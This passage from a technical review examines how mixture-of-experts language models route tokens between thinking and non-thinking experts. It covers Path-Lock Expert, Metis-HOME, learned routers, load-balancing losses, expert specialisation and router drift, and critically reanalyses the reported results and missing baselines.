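The two rows almost certainly come from different generations of Qwen, so the gap between them is not evidence of what separate experts do. The dense figures match those that *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports for a model it calls "Qwen", and that paper trained Qwen2.5-7B and left Qwen3 to future work. The figures for the two specialists in the same table also come from that paper, where the no-think "specialist", at 46.2%, is listed as the Instruct model.

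The released Qwen3-4B is a better comparison. Its no-think mode scored 75.1% with 583 tokens, while Path-Lock Expert scored 1.7 points lower with answers 72% shorter. Reflective words were equally rare in both, at about three per thousand answers. In thinking mode, Path-Lock Expert scored 77.3% and the released model 79.8%. These results fit the pattern on the other benchmarks, where Path-Lock Expert uses far fewer tokens and accuracy barely changes.

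### What the no-think answers teach

The no-think mode's accuracy might come from its teacher, Qwen3-235B, rather than its architecture. Wang and colleagues reply that the dense baseline had the same teacher. This is a good answer for Qwen3-4B, where nothing in the tables contradicts it, but it fails for Qwen2.5-7B.

Wang and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite each chain of reasoning as a brief answer without any reasoning, and trained Path-Lock Expert on these answers instead. No-think accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME24 and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH500. Thinking-mode accuracy fell less, from 60.0% to 53.3% on AIME24 and from 94.8% to 91.0% on MATH500. They argue that if the gains came from imitating a teacher's direct style, an even more direct style should have raised accuracy rather than lowered it.

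The test better supports a different conclusion, that training data strongly affects accuracy. Changing the training answers shifted AIME24 accuracy by 37 points, four times as much as changing the architecture did in the main comparison. The original answers included working that the model needed to solve hard problems. Because the training data has so much influence, a comparison between architectures is worth little unless both models were trained on the same examples.

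The test's caption also conflicts with its figures. It gives the backbone (the model from which Path-Lock Expert starts) as Qwen3-4B-Base, the version with no instruction training, but all four figures for the original data match those listed for the released hybrid in the backbone ablation. In that ablation, the base model scored 20% in thinking mode and 30% in no-think mode on AIME24. If the condensed-data model did start from the base model, the test changed both the backbone and the data, and either could have caused the drop. But that model's 53.3% in thinking mode is much closer to the hybrid's 60% than to the base model's 20%, so the caption may name the wrong backbone. In that case the comparison is sound, apart from the small number of questions behind the 40.0%.

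### One routed model against two specialists

In the control for the cost of sharing, Wang and colleagues started four models from Qwen3-4B-Base. One specialist learned only from reasoned answers and another only from direct ones. A third model had the average of the two specialists' weights, with no router. The fourth was Path-Lock Expert. These are their accuracies and average tokens:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
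|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking specialist | 80.5%, 10,390 | 22.0%, 28,895 | 30.3%, 19,742 |
| Path-Lock, thinking | 82.4%, 8,514 | 21.3%, 27,698 | 34.0%, 18,433 |
| No-think specialist | 64.3%, 358 | 4.7%, 941 | 31.0%, 457 |
| Path-Lock, no-think | 64.5%, 368 | 3.3%, 1,244 | 34.0%, 397 |
| Average of the specialists | 66.5%, 1,044 | 9.3%, 4,062 | 32.9%, 1,152 |

Each mode of the routed model did about as well as the specialist for that mode. The largest differences are under four points, and on AIME24 they amount to less than half a problem. The rates of reflective words also match, at 0.02 per no-think answer on MATH500 for both the routed model and the specialist. A developer can therefore replace two models with one that has 1.67 times the parameters of a single model and get much the same behaviour. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone deciding whether to share the attention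 layers, because it suggests that thinking examples did little damage to direct answering through those layers.

Averaging the specialists' weights produced a blend of their two styles. On MATH500, the averaged model wrote about three times as many tokens as the no-think specialist, used 2.12 reflective words per answer, and scored two points higher in accuracy. The averaged model is a weak stand-in for a dense hybrid, because training one model on both kinds of data lets the weights adjust to each other and lets the model learn to follow the flag.

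This control doesn't include a jointly trained dense model, so it can't show that separate feed-forward layers were necessary. A dense hybrid would probably have done worse here, since joint training in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* made no-think answers seven times as long. But that experiment used a different base model, dataset and source of direct answers.

The control also helps to explain the 44.67% on AIME24 in the main comparison. When trained from the base model, the no-think expert scored only 3.3%, as low as a specialist. Most of the ability behind the 44.67% must therefore have come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which could already solve 63% of the problems. Path-Lock Expert preserved more of that ability than the dense recipe did. It is unknown how much a no-think specialist trained from the same Instruct model would have preserved.

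Another set of results for the base model is hard to reconcile with these. In the backbone ablation, Path-Lock Expert trained from Qwen3-4B-Base wrote an average of 16,224 tokens per no-think answer on MATH500 and reached the 16,384-token limit on AIME24. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a backbone that can already follow instructions. But in the control, a model with the same backbone and architecture averaged 368 tokens on MATH500 and behaved normally. The description of the control does not explain the difference.

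### Where the remaining leakage comes from

Path-Lock Expert's no-think mode still produces a few reflective words, and it produces more of them when the original backbone used more. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used none, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 0.36 per answer, and the released hybrid averaged about 20 in thinking mode. After Path-Lock training, the no-think modes built on these models averaged 0.00, 0.05 and 0.13, respectively. On AIME24, the no-think modes ranked in the same order, with averages of 0.02, 0.35 and 0.39.

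The no-think expert can't have learned to write "wait" from its own training examples. Wang and colleagues suspect the shared attention layers. They suggest that heavy reasoning training changed the representations that attention builds, which both experts receive regardless of the flag. If so, a backbone with a stronger reasoning habit would leak more reasoning into no-think responses.

This is plausible, but the no-think expert is also a copy of the backbone's feed-forward layers, and fine-tuning may not have erased everything it inherited. Either explanation would produce the same ordering. The control with specialists suggests that inheritance matters more than ongoing contact with the thinking mode. When it started from a base model without reasoning training, Path-Lock Expert leaked no more on MATH500 than a specialist that shared nothing. Further experiments could separate the two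 explanations by starting the no-think expert from the feed-forward weights of a less reflective model with matching dimensions, or by giving each mode its own attention layers.

The dataset ablation gives some evidence that reflective behaviour spreads through the shared layers. With the released hybrid as the backbone, no-think answers on AIME24 contained no reflective words after training on OpenR1-Math, but an average of 0.39 per answer after training on Superior-Reasoning, which has longer chains of reasoning. Thinking examples can affect no-think answers only through the shared weights, and Wang and colleagues call the longer chains "contagious". But the direct answers also differed between the two datasets. Accuracy rose from 16% to 40% and length from 906 tokens to 4,708, so the no-think expert may just have learned to write longer answers from its own examples.

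Response length follows the backbone less closely than reflective words do. The Qwen2.5-7B version averages 1,329 tokens on AIME24 when trained on OpenR1-Math, but 4,120 when trained on Superior-Reasoning, as the other versions were. The second figure is almost the same as the Qwen3-4B-Instruct version's 4,101. The ordering by reflective words is suggestive at best, because there are only three backbones and they also differ in size and generation.

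### Baselines that are missing

Wang and colleagues compared Path-Lock Expert with dense models of the original size and with specialists. They didn't test a version with a learned router, although they discuss Metis-HOME, a two-expert model that has one. Their results therefore show that a fixed rule works, but not that it works better than a trained router. Their design argument for the rule is sound, since the flag already identifies the mode and the model doesn't need a router to infer it.

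The Path-Lock Expert experiments also didn't include mode-specific adapters or a wider dense model. The wider model would test whether the gain comes from separation or from the extra parameters, though imperfectly, because it would use all its parameters on every token and so do more computation than Path-Lock Expert. In the tool-use experiments by Li and colleagues, adding capacity to one shared adapter didn't help. That makes capacity a less likely explanation here, but those models were learning a different pair of skills.

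The easiest missing baseline to run is a dense model trained with the loss averaged within each answer, so that long answers don't dominate. If this change alone cut the dense model's token count on AIME24 from 8,665 to close to 4,101, the imbalance between long and short examples would explain most of the leakage.

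## Metis-HOME: the same two experts with a trained router

Path-Lock Expert needs someone to state the mode. *Metis-HOME* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of experts but trains a router to choose between them based on the query. The team, at the Chinese technology company Meituan, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a dense model that takes images as well as text. They wanted to solve two problems with models trained to reason about images, which reason at length about simple questions and get worse at everyday tasks such as reading the text in a picture.

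### From one dense model to two experts

Lan and colleagues first trained the dense model with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 reasoning problems. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and a program gives response $i$ a reward $R_i$, which depends on a correct final answer in the required format. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

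where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If the responses are all right or all wrong there is nothing to compare, so training skips the problem.

Next, Metis-HOME copied each feed-forward layer of the resulting model into a thinking expert and a non-thinking expert, which share the attention layers. Both experts therefore start already trained to reason. The router, a small network in front of them, assigns each whole query to one expert.

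The last stage is fine-tuning on about 8,000 examples of each kind. For the thinking examples, the model attempted each problem eight times. Lan and colleagues dropped the problems it always solved, kept its own correct reasoning for those it sometimes solved, and took reasoning from a stronger outside model for those it never solved. The non-thinking examples are image captions, text-reading tasks and general questions about pictures, all with an empty reasoning block. Each kind of example trains its own expert, and both train the router. For a query $q$ with mode label $m$, the loss is

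$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} - \log p(m \mid q),$$

where $p(m \mid q)$ is the probability that the router gives to the correct label.

The label $m$ is exactly what a control token would have supplied. The router learns to predict this label when the user leaves it out, rather than having to discover a division of labour as routers trained without labels do.

The labels also follow the type of task rather than its difficulty. Mathematics and logic problems are labelled for the thinking expert, and captioning and text reading for the non-thinking one. Lan and colleagues removed the problems that the model always solved, so the training data contained few easy mathematics problems, and none of those were labelled non-thinking. These examples mostly train the router to recognise a query's subject, although Lan and colleagues describe it as judging the query's complexity.

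### Which queries go to the thinking expert

| Benchmarks | Share sent to the thinking expert |
|---|---|
| WeMath, MathVision, MathVerse, DynaMath (mathematics with images) | about 78–98% |
| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | 50.1% |
| MMBench, OCRBench, MMVet (general questions and text reading) | about 2–5% |

Within MMMU, the share ranges from 0% for American literature and fashion design to 100% for calculus and graph theory. This is sensible, but a router that had only learned to recognise subjects would produce the same pattern. Comparing easy and hard questions within calculus would better test whether the router detects difficulty.

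The shares may also depend on more than the router. Lan and colleagues report that the shares start at 100% on every benchmark, when both experts are still copies of the reasoning model and would reason whichever one ran. The shares then fall steeply, which they attribute to how often the marker that closes the reasoning block directly follows the opening marker in the training data. That would affect the text the model writes, not a classifier that runs beforehand, so they probably counted responses with a filled reasoning block. If so, a low share could come from the router, from the expert's own tendency to leave the block empty, or from the system prompt used in fine-tuning, which tells the model to reason about mathematical and logical questions and leave the block empty for general ones.

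On MathVerse, the share rose from 31.1% to 85.2% between steps 200 and 1,400 of fine-tuning, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 49.9%. Lan and colleagues conclude that the extra thinking directly improved accuracy. The experts were also learning during those steps, though, and the two effects can't be separated without forcing the mode at each checkpoint. (The main results list 47.7% for the finished model.)

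### Results and the missing dense baseline

The reasoning average covers six benchmarks, and the general average covers eight. MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, is included in both, so the last column shows the general average without it.

| Model | Reasoning | General | General without MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
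| Metis-HOME | 46.1 | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| Metis-HOME, experts copied from the original model | 45.4 | 70.8 | 70.2 |

Metis-HOME reasons much better than the model it came from and keeps almost all of that model's general ability. The reported gain of 0.9 points in general ability comes entirely from MathVista. Most of the damage from reinforcement learning was on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where the score fell from 88.4 to 61.5, but Metis-HOME scores 87.0. Its reasoning average is close to that of Metis-RISE-7B, the same team's earlier dense reasoning model, which averages 46.4 on reasoning but only 68.4 on general ability.

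It is unclear how much of this the experts contributed, because Lan and colleagues didn't train a dense model on the same 16,000 mixed examples. Half of those examples train general skills, including the text reading that reinforcement learning had damaged. The data alone might therefore have repaired most of the damage, and Lan and colleagues themselves argue that general skills come back with little training. They also didn't compare the router with a fixed rule that sends each benchmark to the expert for its type of task, which would have shown whether the router chose any better.

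The last row of the table comes from an appendix that tests the experts' starting point. Copying the experts from the original model instead of the reinforcement-trained one lowered the reasoning average by 0.7 points and the general average by 0.4. Lan and colleagues see this as support for starting with reinforcement learning, but differences this small could easily be noise. Without that starting point, the model still gained 6.2 of the 6.9 points in reasoning, so most of the improvement seems to come from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may still have helped indirectly if the reinforcement-trained model wrote some of the reasoning examples.

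### When nobody has stated the mode

When a user types a question without setting a flag, a fixed rule can only fall back on a default. Wang and colleagues consider only users who choose the mode themselves. To do better than a default, the system has to infer the mode from the query. A learned router inside the model can do this. A separate classifier could also read the query and insert the control token that Path-Lock Expert expects, but it would make the same kinds of mistake as the router.

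Those mistakes have different costs. Let $a_1(q)$ and $a_0(q)$ be the chances of a correct answer to query $q$ with and without thinking, $n_1(q)$ and $n_0(q)$ the expected numbers of tokens, and $\lambda$ the accuracy that a user would give up to save one token. Thinking is worthwhile when

$$a_1(q) - a_0(q) > \lambda\,\big(n_1(q) - n_0(q)\big).$$

Metis-HOME's router loss includes none of these quantities. It penalizes sending a hard problem to the quick expert and sending a caption to the slow one equally, although the first error usually leads to a wrong answer and the second usually wastes only time and money.

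Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, measured both drawbacks in Qwen3-8B, a dense model. They trained it to choose its mode with the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning block. The figures are averages over MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25. The last column shows the expected score if the mode were chosen at random, with thinking chosen as often as the model chose it on each benchmark. This score is calculated from the original model's accuracy in each mode.

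| Choice of mode | Thinking chosen | Accuracy | Tokens | Weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 100% | 78.6% | 11,970 | – |
| Never thinking | 0% | 43.4% | 3,308 | – |
| Model's choice after fine-tuning | 57.3% | 63.8% | 9,467 | 64.0% |
| Model's choice after further training on the first token | 44.8% | 62.0% | 9,202 | 61.5% |

After fine-tuning, the model chose between modes no better than chance. Kim and colleagues had drawn the examples for each mode at random from the model's correct answers, so the training taught it how to write in each mode but little about when to use it. They then rewarded the model's choice of mode according to how often each mode solved a problem. This helped on MATH500, where the model scored 90.5%, compared with 87.2% for choosing at random, but not on the two harder tests. Distinguishing hard mathematics problems from easier ones is evidently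 much more difficult than distinguishing mathematics from a caption.

The model's choices about whether to think were also poor on other subjects, namely coding and science. The fine-tuned model averaged 30.7% on these questions when it chose for itself, less than the 34.0% it scored when forced never to think. The further training raised its average to 45.4%, still below the 53.8% it reached when forced to think.

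Kim and colleagues also count harmful and wasteful choices for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500, but these counts equal all of the model's wrong answers in each mode. For the counts to be right, the other mode must have been able to solve every problem the model got wrong, which is implausible. The forced-mode scores are therefore better evidence.

A learned router has the advantage of outputting a probability, so a developer can set the threshold it must reach before the model skips thinking. With Qwen3-8B, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the share of thinking from 38% to 60% and accuracy in mathematics from 60.8% to 63.0%.

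Thinking can lower a model's accuracy. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing the mode on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 53.3% to 70.0% on the 2025 AIME problems, but lowered it from 35.9% to 21.6% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Even a crude router can beat either mode alone if different modes suit different questions. When the model first rated each question's difficulty and then answered in the matching mode, it averaged 44.1%, compared with 40.9% for always thinking and 42.4% for never thinking. Its average rose to 47.6%, with fewer tokens, when a prompt told it to choose the mode within a single response.

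Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model with an adjustable thinking budget, did worse with the same crude router than with full thinking. It scored 51.5% with full thinking, 27.0% without thinking, and 39.2% with the router. Always thinking may be more accurate for some models, so a developer should measure both modes before adding a router.

### One choice for each stretch of movement

Metis-HOME's router selects an expert once per query. Wang and colleagues describe its routers as token-level, but Lan and colleagues describe a single global router for whole queries. One selection is enough if the task stays the same throughout, but a robot fetching a mug has to reach, grasp, carry and release it, and these steps may need different experts.

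*Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) lets the expert change during such a task. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The paper's VLA uses a transformer to produce a short sequence of movements at a time. The transformer's feed-forward layers have 16 low-rank adapters as experts, and its attention is shared. A small router takes the images, the instruction and the robot's position as input, and its choice applies to every layer for one forward pass. The paper is unclear about whether the choice can change between the several passes that refine a single sequence.

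The router was trained together with the experts, without skill labels and with an extra loss term to spread the work among them. On LIBERO-10, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, some experts still came to match recognisable phases of the tasks. One matched carrying a grasped object to its destination, another matched letting go and lifting the gripper, and a third matched approaching and grasping objects with thin handles. Two experts each accounted for 35–45% of the router's choices on the same five tasks and almost none on the others. Some of the rest were used mainly for one task, and six of the 16 were largely unused.

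Shah and colleagues then overrode the router to check that the experts differed. With the grasping expert selected, the robot tried to grasp even in a task where the router had never chosen that expert, and selecting it again after a missed grasp let the robot recover. These tests suggest that the experts had learned skills that the router did not always use well. However, Shah and colleagues give only a handful of examples and no success rate, and they acknowledge that experts sometimes did things unrelated to their apparent skill. They describe overall performance as comparable to a dense model with the same training, so the benefit is that people can inspect and steer the policy.

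### Choosing by stage of reasoning

In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted the expert to change within a single response. Their model operates a phone, and at each step it summarises the screen, plans the next subtask, decides on an action and writes the command that carries it out. They blame dense models' weakness in the later stages on an imbalance in their data, where the first two stages make up 80% of the tokens. Their model is built from the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and has a feed-forward expert for each stage, while all stages share the same attention.

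Liu and colleagues argue that sending each token to the expert for its stage fails because a transformer processes each earlier token only once. For example, if the planning expert has processed the screen summary, then when the model decides on an action, the action expert processes only the new tokens. It has access to the summary only through vectors that the planning expert helped to produce.

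CoME avoids this by running every token through all four experts. Each expert has its own channel, a separate copy of the token's vector that passes through all the blocks, and the channels don't mix until the end. If $h_e$ is the vector in channel $e$ after the last block, a router computes a weight $p_e$ for each channel, and the output head receives

$$\hat h = \sum_{e=1}^{4} p_e\,h_e.$$

Each expert then processes the whole context separately, and the router only selects which expert's output to use for the next token. This is close to running four models that share their attention weights. It loses the usual compute savings of a mixture of experts, because all four feed-forward layers run on every token and attention must process four channels.

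The router trains on stage labels and selects the right expert 99% of the time. The stages always come in the same order, so a rule that detects where each stage ends could probably replace the router.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the model chose the right action on two sets of phone tasks, AITZ and AMEX. Their final training step teaches the model to prefer responses whose intermediate steps help predict the correct action.

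| Model | AITZ | AMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2VL-MoE (ordinary token routing) | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Best dense model | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| CoME without preference training or router training | 60.1% | 62.0% |
| CoME without preference training | 62.9% | 67.3% |
| CoME, complete | 67.0% | 72.6% |

The complete CoME system beats the best dense model on both sets, but only because of preference training, which the other models did not receive. Without that training, CoME is two to three points ahead of the token-routed model, but uses about five billion parameters per token compared with three billion. Without router training as well, CoME falls behind the token-routed model.

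CoME's lead could come from its stage labels rather than from letting every expert read the whole context, since the token-routed model had no such labels and spread its experts almost evenly over the stages. A direct test of the argument against token routing would have to include a model that sends each token to the expert for its stage by a fixed rule. In the tool-use experiments by Li and colleagues, a rule of that kind switched adapters within a response and did about as well as two separate models, so an expert may not need to process all the earlier tokens itself.

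## What learned routers do in ordinary mixture-of-experts language models

Metis-HOME trained its router on labels that matched each query to an expert. Routers in ordinary mixture-of-experts language models get no such labels and learn from next-token prediction, so any specialisation among the experts is a side effect. These routers partly separate languages and topics, but the separation is hard to predict. Most developers also need a loss term to keep all the experts in use, and this term works against the separation.

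### How next-token prediction trains a router

Write $s_j$ for the router's score for expert $j$, $g_j$ for the expert's weight after a softmax over the $k$ experts chosen out of $N$, and $y$ for the layer's output. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive how the token's loss $C$ changes with a chosen expert's score:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\nabla_y C\cdot\big(E_j(x) - y\big).$$

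The bracket is the difference between this expert's output and the blend of all $k$ outputs. If moving the blend towards the expert's output would lower the loss, training raises the expert's score. The gradient is zero for an expert outside the chosen $k$. That expert did not run, so the loss contains no information about whether it would have done better.

A learned router can collapse onto a few experts. An expert that by chance receives many tokens early in training improves faster than the others, so the router sends it even more tokens, and the rest hardly change. Uneven loads also slow training, because developers usually spread the experts over many processors. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) gives both problems as reasons to balance the load.

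### The load-balancing loss

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \lambda N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,\bar p_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of expert selections in a batch that go to expert $i$, $\bar p_i$ is the average probability that the router gives this expert, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is a count and has no gradient, so training acts on the probabilities. For one token with router probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, in a batch of $T$ tokens, the gradient with respect to the score of expert $i$ is

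$$\frac{\lambda N}{T}\,p_i\Big(f_i - \sum_{j} p_j f_j\Big).$$

Training therefore lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones. Yoon and colleagues point out that this formula does not depend on what the experts would do with the token.

The penalty can also push against separation. Suppose there are two experts and the router is always certain, so that $\bar p_i = f_i$. Leaving out $\lambda$, the penalty is as follows:

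| Case | Share of tokens per expert | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per behaviour, both behaviours equally common | 50%, 50% | 1.00 |
| One expert per behaviour, one behaviour nine times as common | 90%, 10% | 1.64 |
| One expert per behaviour, batch contains only one behaviour | 100%, 0% | 2.00 |
| Collapse onto one expert | 100%, 0% | 2.00 |

If each expert handles one behaviour, the experts are used equally only when every batch contains the behaviours in equal amounts. When a batch contains only one behaviour, a balancing loss penalises perfect separation as much as complete collapse. Path-Lock Expert trains on batches of a single mode, so computing a balancing loss within each batch would work against the paper's design.

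The amount of text used to compute the balance therefore matters. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues note in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) that many training programs by default balance only over the text on one processor, often a single sequence. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared this default with balancing over the whole batch of 512 or 1,024 sequences. Experts hardly specialised by domain under the default, but with the wider balance many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematical text. The developers of Sigma-MoE-Tiny also balance over the whole batch, because strict local balance could spread the tokens of one domain evenly over all the experts.

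### A test in which the right division is known

A router is hard to judge on ordinary text because nobody knows the ideal assignment of tokens to experts. Falke and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal amounts of text from Wikipedia articles in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts. Their model has a single mixture-of-experts layer that runs four of its 32 experts per token, so each language can have four experts to itself.

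Learned routers were compared with a partly fixed reference router. In the reference router, a separate classifier identifies tokens that clearly belong to one language, and a rule sends them to that language's four experts. The router learns where to send other tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names.

The reference router reached a lower loss than every learned router tested, but only when its rule covered about half the tokens. When the rule covered all of them, the loss was higher than with fully learned routing. A likely reason is that each language's experts then had to learn digits and punctuation separately, although a language label doesn't describe those tokens.

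Falke and colleagues tested how balancing affects separation by measuring the share of each expert's clear tokens that came from its main language. They trained 98 versions with different balancing methods, strengths and amounts of text. Weaker balancing made experts purer but their use less even. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of one allowed experts to be both purer and more evenly used, while which of the four balancing methods they used made little difference. Strict limits on how many tokens an expert may process removed the benefit, because the model must skip tokens above the limit.

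The effect also appeared in a model with 9.6 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary data. Balancing over more sequences lowered the loss, although every version spread the load across experts equally well. The largest improvements were on specialised text, such as mathematics and scientific papers.

### What the experts specialise in

Languages are the clearest case of separation in a large model. Chen, Cai and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). The model has 48 layers of 128 experts and runs eight experts in each layer for each token. They found that related languages tend to use the same experts. Experts used mostly for one language were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle ones.

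They then disabled these language-specific experts and tested the model on school mathematics in each language:

| Experts disabled | Swahili | Bengali | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 88.8% | 92.8% |
| Early layers | 6.8% | 53.6% | 85.6% | 92.0% |
| Middle layers | 48.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Late layers | 20.4% | 72.4% | 90.4% | 94.4% |

Disabling another language's experts lowered accuracy by only about a point on average. Swahili and Bengali therefore depend on experts of their own, although the router was not explicitly trained to separate them. English also has many such experts, but its accuracy on this test hardly depends on them.

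For topics, the evidence is more mixed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped MMLU questions into nine subjects and listed, for each subject, the experts with the highest average router weights in three models. The lists for any two subjects overlapped by 87% on average. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this means two subjects usually shared seven or eight of their eight experts. The paper calls such a group a "Standing Committee" that handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts supply knowledge of particular subjects. However, it records router weights at the last token of each question by default, and multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so some of the overlap may come from the format.

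Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found much more specialisation in the same model by measuring what each expert contributes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the strength $a_i$ of an active feature divides exactly into one part per expert:

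$$a_i = \sum_{j} g_j\,\big(w_i \cdot E_j(x)\big) + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the autoencoder's weights for that feature. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the positive contributions to a feature on average, although the highest router weight averaged only 23%. In each of the three layers they studied, 57–62% of about a million features had exactly one dominant expert.

Another language model described the features that each expert dominates. One expert's features concerned Java and Android code, another's front-end web code, and a third's geography and weather. These results are compatible with a large overlap in router weights, because an expert may run on every subject and still be the main source of a few narrow features.

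According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), individual neurons specialise by domain, and those for a given domain are more concentrated in some experts than in others. The router can therefore prefer certain experts for a topic even when no expert is devoted to it. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) found that experts specialised in mathematics cluster in certain layers in all four models it examined.

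Very small experts are easier to interpret one by one. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, where each expert had a single hidden neuron. They judged that about 15% of the experts promote words from one clear category, such as European capitals or "before", "after" and "prior", and that another 65% are moderately mixed. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts, but blocking the experts they had identified for numbers or for linking words like "moreover" had almost no effect.

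None of these studies examined whether a learned router separates reasoning from direct answering. Qwen3-30B-A3B has both modes, so comparing the experts it uses in each would be an easy experiment.

### How much the routing design matters

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak compared ways of choosing experts in models with 76–85 million parameters. Their main design learns a direction for each expert and chooses the experts whose directions best match the token's vector. Five variants of it, which differed for instance in how often a token is routed again within a layer, finished within 0.8 points of each other in perplexity over 15 runs. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Other choices made more difference:

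| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Matching directions, equally large router | 33.14 |
| Matching directions, router about a fifth as large | 33.93 |
| Random router, never trained | 35.03 |
| Experts assigned by the token's position | 36.04 |
| Dense model, same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Dense model, same total parameters | 29.36 |

In Ternovtsii and Bilak's experiments, both untrained routers did worse than the dense model with the same computation per token, so the extra parameters helped only when routing was learned. They describe the loss of quality without learned routing as graceful. The results for untrained routers come from single runs, and the experts are far smaller than those in practical models.

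This isn't evidence against rules that use labels. A token's position reveals little about its content, so an expert chosen by position has little to specialise in. A mode flag or language label carries relevant information, and in the tests by Falke and colleagues, a rule based on such a label beat learned routing for half the tokens.

The experiments also show why a developer can't plan a model around the roles its experts learn. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained the same design twice from different random starts. Some experts in the two models promoted sets of words that overlapped far more than chance would produce, but the weights of those experts were no more alike than random vectors. Part of the same division of labour had formed again in different places.

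### How often another set of experts would have done better

A router never learns what the experts it passed over would have done. Yoon and colleagues measured this by letting four models solve competition problems and keeping correct solutions. At each token, they replaced the router's choice in one layer with 32 alternatives of the same size, drawn from the experts with the highest scores. They then checked which set gave the highest probability to the next token of the correct solution. For the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found:

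| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's choice was best | Probability, router's choice | Probability, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

A random pick from the 33 candidates would be the best one 3% of the time. On harder tokens, the router picks the best candidate less often than that, and the same is true for most of the other models, layers and benchmarks. But on about four fifths of tokens, the choice makes little difference.

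The 20-point gap for the hardest tokens overstates what a better router could achieve. The best of the 33 sets can be identified only after seeing the correct token, and some set will always do well by chance. The alternatives are also random variations on the router's own choice, so the best and worst sets will tend to be among them. The router's choice ranked in the top ten for 37% of the hardest tokens, compared with 30% for a random pick. It was about average among similar sets, which is still disappointing because the router's only function is to choose experts.

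Yoon and colleagues also retrained the last layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions, rewarding it for choosing better sets of experts, and kept all other weights fixed. Both models tested then solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts. They take this as proof that some errors come from routing, since the experts had not changed.

A fixed rule doesn't solve this problem. It never compares the experts on a token either, and it can't be retrained to choose better.

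### Router drift in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, one program generates each response and another runs it through the model again to compute the gradient. By then the weights may have changed, and the two programs may round numbers differently. Small differences can make the router choose different experts for the same token on the second pass. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this router drift in *Router Drift Control*.

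Comparing the probabilities from the two passes can't reliably detect a difference in routing. Suppose the passes use the same experts except that one runs $e_1$ and the other $e_2$. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ have equal router weights and give the same output for this token, the layer's output and every probability the model computes are the same in both passes. But the gradient reaches $e_1$ in one case and $e_2$ in the other, so training can update a different expert from the one used to write the response. If the experts are meant to keep behaviours apart, such an update goes to the wrong behaviour's weights.

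Jin and colleagues measure drift by comparing how often each expert ran in the two passes over a response, then discard the 8% of responses with the most drift. An earlier method called replay instead forces the second pass to use the experts from the first. This keeps the two passes consistent, but it withholds training from experts that the current router would have chosen. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B while other processors were still generating responses with older weights. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems:

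| Correction | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| None | 57.1% |
| Replay | 60.9% |
| Reweighting by probability | 59.9% |
| Reweighting and discarding responses | 65.4% |

With fresh responses and a single update per batch, discarding did not improve the score (75.5%, against 75.7% for reweighting alone). It is also uncertain whether discarding is better than replay, because the team did not combine replay with reweighting. Uncorrected training broke down after about 100 steps, but reweighting alone prevented this without using any information about experts. Drift is therefore one part of the mismatch between the two passes, and the rest affects dense models too.

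### Theory for and against learned routing

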